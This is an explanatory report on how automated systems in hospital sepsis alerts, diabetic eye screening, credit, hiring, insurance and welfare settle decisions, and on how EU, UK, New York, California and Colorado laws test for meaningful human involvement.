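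*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version outperformed the first in all four. But at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, staff would have had to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

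If one alert in 35 is a true case, responding is worthwhile when missing a case is more than 34 times as bad as responding unnecessarily. A quick look at the patient easily meets that threshold, but giving every flagged patient antibiotics may not. At ten minutes each, 35 quick looks would still take a nurse almost six hours.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this partly to alert fatigue and workload. The figure is weak evidence about the current version of the model. A nurse may also go to the bedside without clicking "acknowledge", so an unacknowledged alert was not necessarily overridden. Wong and colleagues did not measure how staff responded.

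Low response is not inevitable. The same article describes TREWS, a sepsis tool that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, and says a trial at several hospitals showed lower mortality. It attributes part of the difference between the two tools to that collaboration, though they also differ in their training data and in how hospitals introduced them.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours. This filtering needs its own row on a stage map, because a patient who gets worse during those hours sets off no new alert. Staff can still see the patient, however, and can notice that she is getting worse without an alert. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeats substantially reduced the alert burden but did not make the alerts more accurate.

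### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but screening can prevent most of this vision loss. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. A clinic photographs the patient's retina, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see a specialist. No clinician reviews the image at that visit. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is unusual.

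Acquisition is assisted because staff take the photographs, while analysis is automatic. Decision selection is at level 7 if the clinic simply accepts the result. Action implementation is manual because someone has to arrange the appointment and the patient has to attend.

In the main trial of 900 patients, the device detected 87.2% of people with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The device refers about 87 of them and misses 13. It also refers about 84 healthy patients. A specialist can correct those 84 false alarms. But nobody looks again at the 829 patients whom the device cleared, including the 13 with the disease, unless they come back with symptoms or for another screening.

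Faster results help only if patients act on them. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes the ACCESS trial, which tested autonomous screening in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the test at a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral and education. Of those with abnormal results, 64% saw an eye specialist. At that rate, 31 of the 87 patients correctly referred in the example would not see a specialist, more than twice as many as the device missed. The example combines accuracy and attendance figures from different trials, but it shows why a clinic should track whether referred patients attend their appointments as well as how often the device makes errors.

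### Nine profiles compared

The table gives one system for each sector. The settling stage is the stage after which the outcome rarely changes. "Mixed" means the operator varies or the available evidence doesn't identify one.

| Sector and system | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action | Settling stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit (Upstart) | Automatic | Automatic | 7 or higher | Automatic | Analysis | Company says over 90% of loans are fully automated; refusals unknown |
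| Child protection (Allegheny) | Assisted | Automatic | 1 or 4 | Manual | Decision, by staff | Overrides of roughly 25–39% in early years |
| Hospital alerts (Epic) | Automatic | Automatic | 1 | Manual | Decision, by staff | 13% of alerts acknowledged at one health system |
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | Assisted | Automatic | 7 | Manual | Analysis | No clinician reads the image during the visit |
| Hiring (imaginary company) | Automatic | Automatic | 8, then 1 | Automatic | Acquisition | Illustration only: nobody opened 950 of 990 rejected applications |
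| Pretrial release (Public Safety Assessment) | Mixed | Automatic | 4 | Manual | Decision, by judges | Utah judges rejected about 72% of recommendations to release without cash bail |
| Health insurance (PxDx) | Automatic | Automatic | 7 or higher to pay; 4 to deny | Automatic | Analysis | Cigna says software pays 94% of the claims it checks |
| Welfare checks (Dutch benefits model) | Automatic | Automatic | 8 to choose files; 1 to set benefit | Mixed | Acquisition | Applications passed over by the model skipped the manual check |
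| Radiology (triage software) | Automatic | Assisted | 1 | Manual | Analysis, by radiologists | Radiologists still read every scan, though delay can decide the outcome for stroke patients |

The evidence is strongest for pretrial release, which has been studied in randomised trials, and weakest for hiring and credit. Employers rarely publish how many applications they reject at each step, and the company's credit figure leaves out refusals.

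### What could explain the differences

High case volume alone doesn't explain why sectors automate different stages. That explanation fits health insurance, where Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials in bulk, but not hospital alerts, where Epic's model can score a patient 96 times a day and people still choose the treatment. Volume gives an organisation a reason to automate analysis, but it doesn't determine who makes the decision. These nine examples can't prove why sectors differ.

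Urgency doesn't fully explain how much of a decision is automated. It explains why radiology software moves suspected strokes up the list, but eye screening automates more of the decision even though diabetic eye disease usually develops over years. Sepsis is also urgent, but its treatment remains manual.

Organisations might automate more when other people bear the consequences of their mistakes. PxDx fits this explanation, because a wrongly denied patient gets the bill. IDx-DR is an exception, because its manufacturer accepts liability. Credit fits only partly, because the lender loses money on a bad loan, but an unjustified refusal mostly harms the applicant.

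Lenders also see whether borrowers repay, so they can correct a model that approves too many bad loans. Employers automate many hiring gates without such feedback on the people they reject. In Allegheny, researchers can follow later removals through county records, but Rittenhouse and colleagues say that screeners don't learn what happened to the families they assessed.

Professional licensing may explain why a licensed doctor still reads the scan in radiology. But eye specialists are licensed too, and a regulator authorised IDx-DR to give results without them.

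The last explanation is the reviewer's access to the person or the raw data. Allegheny fits well, because screeners who had heard the call noticed many cases where the faulty scores were too low. Utah's judges don't fit, because they had only paper files and still rejected most recommendations to release people without cash bail. The judges were free to disagree, whereas naviHealth's coordinators reportedly were not, even though they had access to clinical information.

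Together, people's access to evidence and their freedom to disagree with the software explain more about which stage settles a decision than volume or urgency does. They don't explain why designers automated a stage, and neither guarantees that a person will decide better than the software.

### Variation within a sector

One product can have different effects in different places. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alarms. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the model's first version in August 2025.

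Stage profiles also change over time. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a low-risk protocol in Allegheny County that made no investigation the default for scores below 11 in homes with no child under 12. By 2024 the county had extended the protocol to scores of up to 12 in homes with no child under seven, so the default applied to more families even though the tool had the same name.

A supplier's description of a system may also differ from how its customers use it. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* compares several eye screening programmes. Clinics at Johns Hopkins used LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) as fully automated software, while another American programme used it to assist human graders. An investigator who relied on the supplier's word "autonomous" would record automatic analysis in both programmes and miss the human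 graders in the second.

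## Which stage the law looks at

Whether eye screening software works alone or assists a human grader can also determine which laws apply to it. Many laws on automated decisions cover only pipelines in which a person has little or no part in the decision. Others apply based on what the software infers about people, regardless of who signs the result. The same pipeline can therefore be covered by one law but not another.

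### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. That wording seems to concern decision selection, so a company that only calculates scores could argue that Article 22 does not apply to it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice describes how a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions, a position much like Workday's in *Mobley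 v. Workday*.

The court saw a gap in protection if only the lender's act counted as a decision. A person affected by an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it would not owe the person that information. The lender might owe it but could not supply it, because a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

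The court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Producing such a score is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. The person also has safeguards, such as the right to contest the result.

The ruling extended Article 22 from decision selection to analysis, but only where the analysis largely settles the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that this relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The EU court interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court, according to a CJEU press release. The German court also doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the relevant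 paragraph regulated the use of a score but not its production.

To judge whether a lender draws strongly on a score, an investigator should calculate how often it refuses people with low scores, and then check whether it had other reasons to refuse them. The overall rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not establish this. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, of whom 40 have low scores, and it refuses 20 of those 40 and lends to everyone else. Its decisions match the score in 980 cases, or 98%, but it refused only half of the applicants with low scores.

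### What a reviewer has to do

SCHUFA concerned two organisations, one that scored and one that decided. When one organisation does both, more depends on the reviewer. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply automated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

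The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on the kind of explanation that SCHUFA had withheld. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

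The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not set a minimum reading time or override rate, though ministers can define meaningful involvement further in regulations.

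British law now permits most solely automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. If a human reviewer adds nothing to a decision, an EU company may therefore be breaching a prohibition, whereas a British company would usually have to provide these safeguards.

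### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended use matters more than what its reviewer does. The Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding eligibility for public benefits. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type, or a preparatory task for a later human assessment. Two other exemptions cover software that improves finished human work and software that detects patterns in past decisions.

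None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of them such as their reliability or performance at work. Scoring a benefits claimant's risk normally counts as profiling. The supplier can't avoid the high-risk category by calling the score "preparatory", even if a caseworker reads every file.

The profiling exception thus covers automated analysis, but automated acquisition can still fall outside it. A tool that summarizes a long asylum interview might qualify as preparatory if it doesn't evaluate anyone, even though an omission from the summary could change the outcome.

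For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight by people with the necessary training and authority, and it names automation bias as something they should understand. These duties do not yet apply. For the listed uses, an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### New York City's hiring law

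New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools, publication of the results and notice to candidates. The law covers a tool if its score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors.

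That test depends on how much weight the analysis carries in the final choice, which an applicant can't see. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with nothing on its website may have no such tool or may have concluded that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply.

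A 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that enforcement was weak as well. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Two California rules on human involvement

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that its output is used without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If a person meets those conditions, the regulations do not cover the technology, however good or bad its output is.

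From 1 July 2027, a separate law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that an employer who "primarily relies" on a system must have a person corroborate the result, but the law doesn't define "primarily relies". If the person can't corroborate the result, the employer can't use it. The employee must receive a notice afterwards, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $500 per violation.

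Whether a review catches an error can depend on which evidence the reviewer uses to corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that analyses timecards and flags an employee as a chronic absentee. Her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't discipline her based on the flag. But the law lets the reviewer choose between the data behind the output and other supporting information. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would find the same absences and might confirm the mistake.

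SB 947 does not cover hiring. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an earlier bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he objected to notices for "even the most innocuous tools" and wanted first to see how well the privacy regulations worked.

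### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the dropped requirements, including annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires notice before the use of a covered tool, an explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome and, on request, a chance to correct wrong data and obtain human review.

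Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a tool if it "materially influences" an important decision in a field such as employment, lending, insurance or housing. The tool's output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options. A human signature does not automatically exempt a tool. The law firm ZwillGen thinks a company might still avoid coverage if a reviewer actually examined every output alongside its inputs and judged independently.

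State officials then had to specify how to recognise influence. Their October 2026 draft rules presumed it whenever the decision-maker saw a tool's output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). If a manager saw a promotion tool's scores and made a decision that matched them, the presumption would apply even if the manager had also interviewed every candidate and read their files. The employer could rebut it with evidence. Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) reports that an August draft also covered output that screens the data a decision-maker sees. That would bring some filtering within the test.

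The law excludes advertising, so it does not cover the software that chooses who sees a job advert. It also excludes fraud prevention and tools used solely to summarise, organise or route information for human review. Its list of covered fields includes public benefits, but the state's Department of Law considers that the law does not apply to state and local governments (reported in Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026)). On that reading, the law would not apply to the imaginary benefits office.

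The department adopted final rules in November. Enforcement may start later than January because the AI company xAI is challenging the law in court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides on that request.

### Clinicians and insurance denials

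Some laws specify which profession must make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets health insurers use AI when reviewing requests for care. But only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity. That person must consider the patient's medical history, the patient's individual circumstances and the requesting provider's recommendation. The federal WISeR programme also requires a clinician for denials.

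SB 1120 concerns decision selection and the evidence behind it. The software's analysis must consider the individual patient, not only data about groups. An insurer would break the law if its physicians signed denials in bulk without looking at records, but the patient would receive the same letter as after a careful review. A regulator would need reading times and document logs to detect the violation. The law would probably not have helped the patients in the nH Predict dispute, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

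### One pipeline under eight laws

Suppose software scores 1,000 job applications, ranks them, and marks 100 people for interview and 900 for rejection. A recruiter sees the score beside each CV and keeps each CV open for an average of 20 seconds. She can change any mark, and she changes 20 by inviting 15 of the 900 people marked for rejection and rejecting 5 of the 100 marked for interview. She therefore follows 98% of the marks overall and rejects 98.3% of the people marked for rejection.

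The table assumes that the employer uses this pipeline in each place in turn and is large enough for every law to apply. The results are only likely readings of the laws, because no court has ruled on these facts.

| Law | What the test depends on | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision selection, or analysis on which the decision draws strongly | Covered | A mark for rejection nearly always leads to rejection, and 20 seconds suggests a token review |
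| EU AI Act | Intended use and profiling | High-risk | The software evaluates applicants; the recruiter makes no difference |
| UK Act of 2025 | Human involvement in decision selection | Probably covered | She has authority but little time, and profiling largely produces the result |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Weight given to the output | Probably covered | The score seems to outweigh everything else, though the employer makes the first assessment |
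| California privacy regulations | Human involvement in decision selection | Uncertain | She sees the CV and can change the result, but may not have analysed either |
| California SB 947 | Reliance on software for firing or discipline | Not covered | The decision is about hiring |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Influence of the output | Covered | The score and ranking affect who gets an interview, and the October draft would presume influence |
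| California SB 1120 | Who decides medical necessity | Not covered | The employer is not reviewing requests for care |

The two "not covered" results depend on what is being decided. If the employer used the same pipeline to choose people for dismissal, SB 947 would apply. The recruiter's glance might satisfy the ban on relying "solely" on software, but the employer would still need someone to corroborate each dismissal. If a health insurer used the pipeline to deny care, SB 1120 would require a qualified clinician in the recruiter's place.

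Small changes to the pipeline can alter the other results. If the recruiter opened only the top 100 CVs, software alone would have rejected 900 people, and the California privacy regulations would clearly apply to them. If the software only summarized each CV instead of scoring it, it would probably fall outside the New York City and Colorado laws.

### Signatures that leave the outcomes unchanged

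An employer can add a person to a pipeline without changing who gets rejected. Suppose software rejects the 900 applicants by itself, and the employer then asks a manager to approve the list. He spends half an hour on it, or two seconds per person, and accepts every rejection. A law that covered only decisions with no human in them would no longer protect those 900 people.

Most of the newer tests require more than a human's presence. California's privacy regulations require analysis as well as authority, and British law requires meaningful involvement. But an employer can document a reviewer's authority and training much more easily than whether the reviewer thought about the decision. The training certificate, the job description that mentions overrides and the log of opened files may all be genuine even if the reviewer accepts every recommendation on the screen.

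Colorado's definition of meaningful human review comes closer to addressing the problem. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". That standard applies only to reviews that people request after an adverse outcome, not to the original decision, and the company has to offer a review only where commercially reasonable. The adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

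A law also should not demand a minimum number of overrides, because a reviewer could meet it by rejecting sound suggestions. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at Colorado's October hearing disagreed over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome. Independence is harder to prove, but it is the better standard because a careful reviewer will often agree with accurate software.

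### The cost of proving influence

Businesses object that tests of actual influence are expensive and hard to predict. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, told Colorado that the state's threshold was far lower than California's and could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the presumption narrowed. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs and pointed out that its promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind later enforcement.

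The objection has merit, because a match between the software's output and a recruiter's decision is weak evidence that the software influenced her. Suppose the software and a recruiter who ignores its scores each reject 900 of 1,000 applicants, and their choices are unrelated. They would both reject about 810 of the same applicants by chance. If the scores were on her screen, Colorado's draft presumption would apply to those 810 rejections, although the software had changed none of them.

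An employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026). Recording a judgement first is also one of the better ways to measure a reviewer's contribution. At five minutes per CV, doing this for all 1,000 applicants would take about 83 hours, compared with less than six for the 20-second glances. A sample of 100 would take about eight hours and show how often the recruiter follows the software, but not how she decided about a particular applicant outside the sample.

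But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and a rejected applicant has no access to the logs. New York City lets employers judge whether the law covers their own tools, so outsiders can't distinguish an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. A list of uses, as in the EU AI Act, is easier to apply because nobody has to measure influence. However, it also covers scores that reviewers ignore, which imposes compliance costs without protecting anyone.

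How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on the consequences of coverage. If influence were wrongly presumed in Colorado, a company would mainly have to provide some notices, explanations and reviews on request. A court has more reason to insist on evidence of how lenders actually use a score before treating it as a decision under Article 22, because a mistake there could make the scoring itself unlawful.
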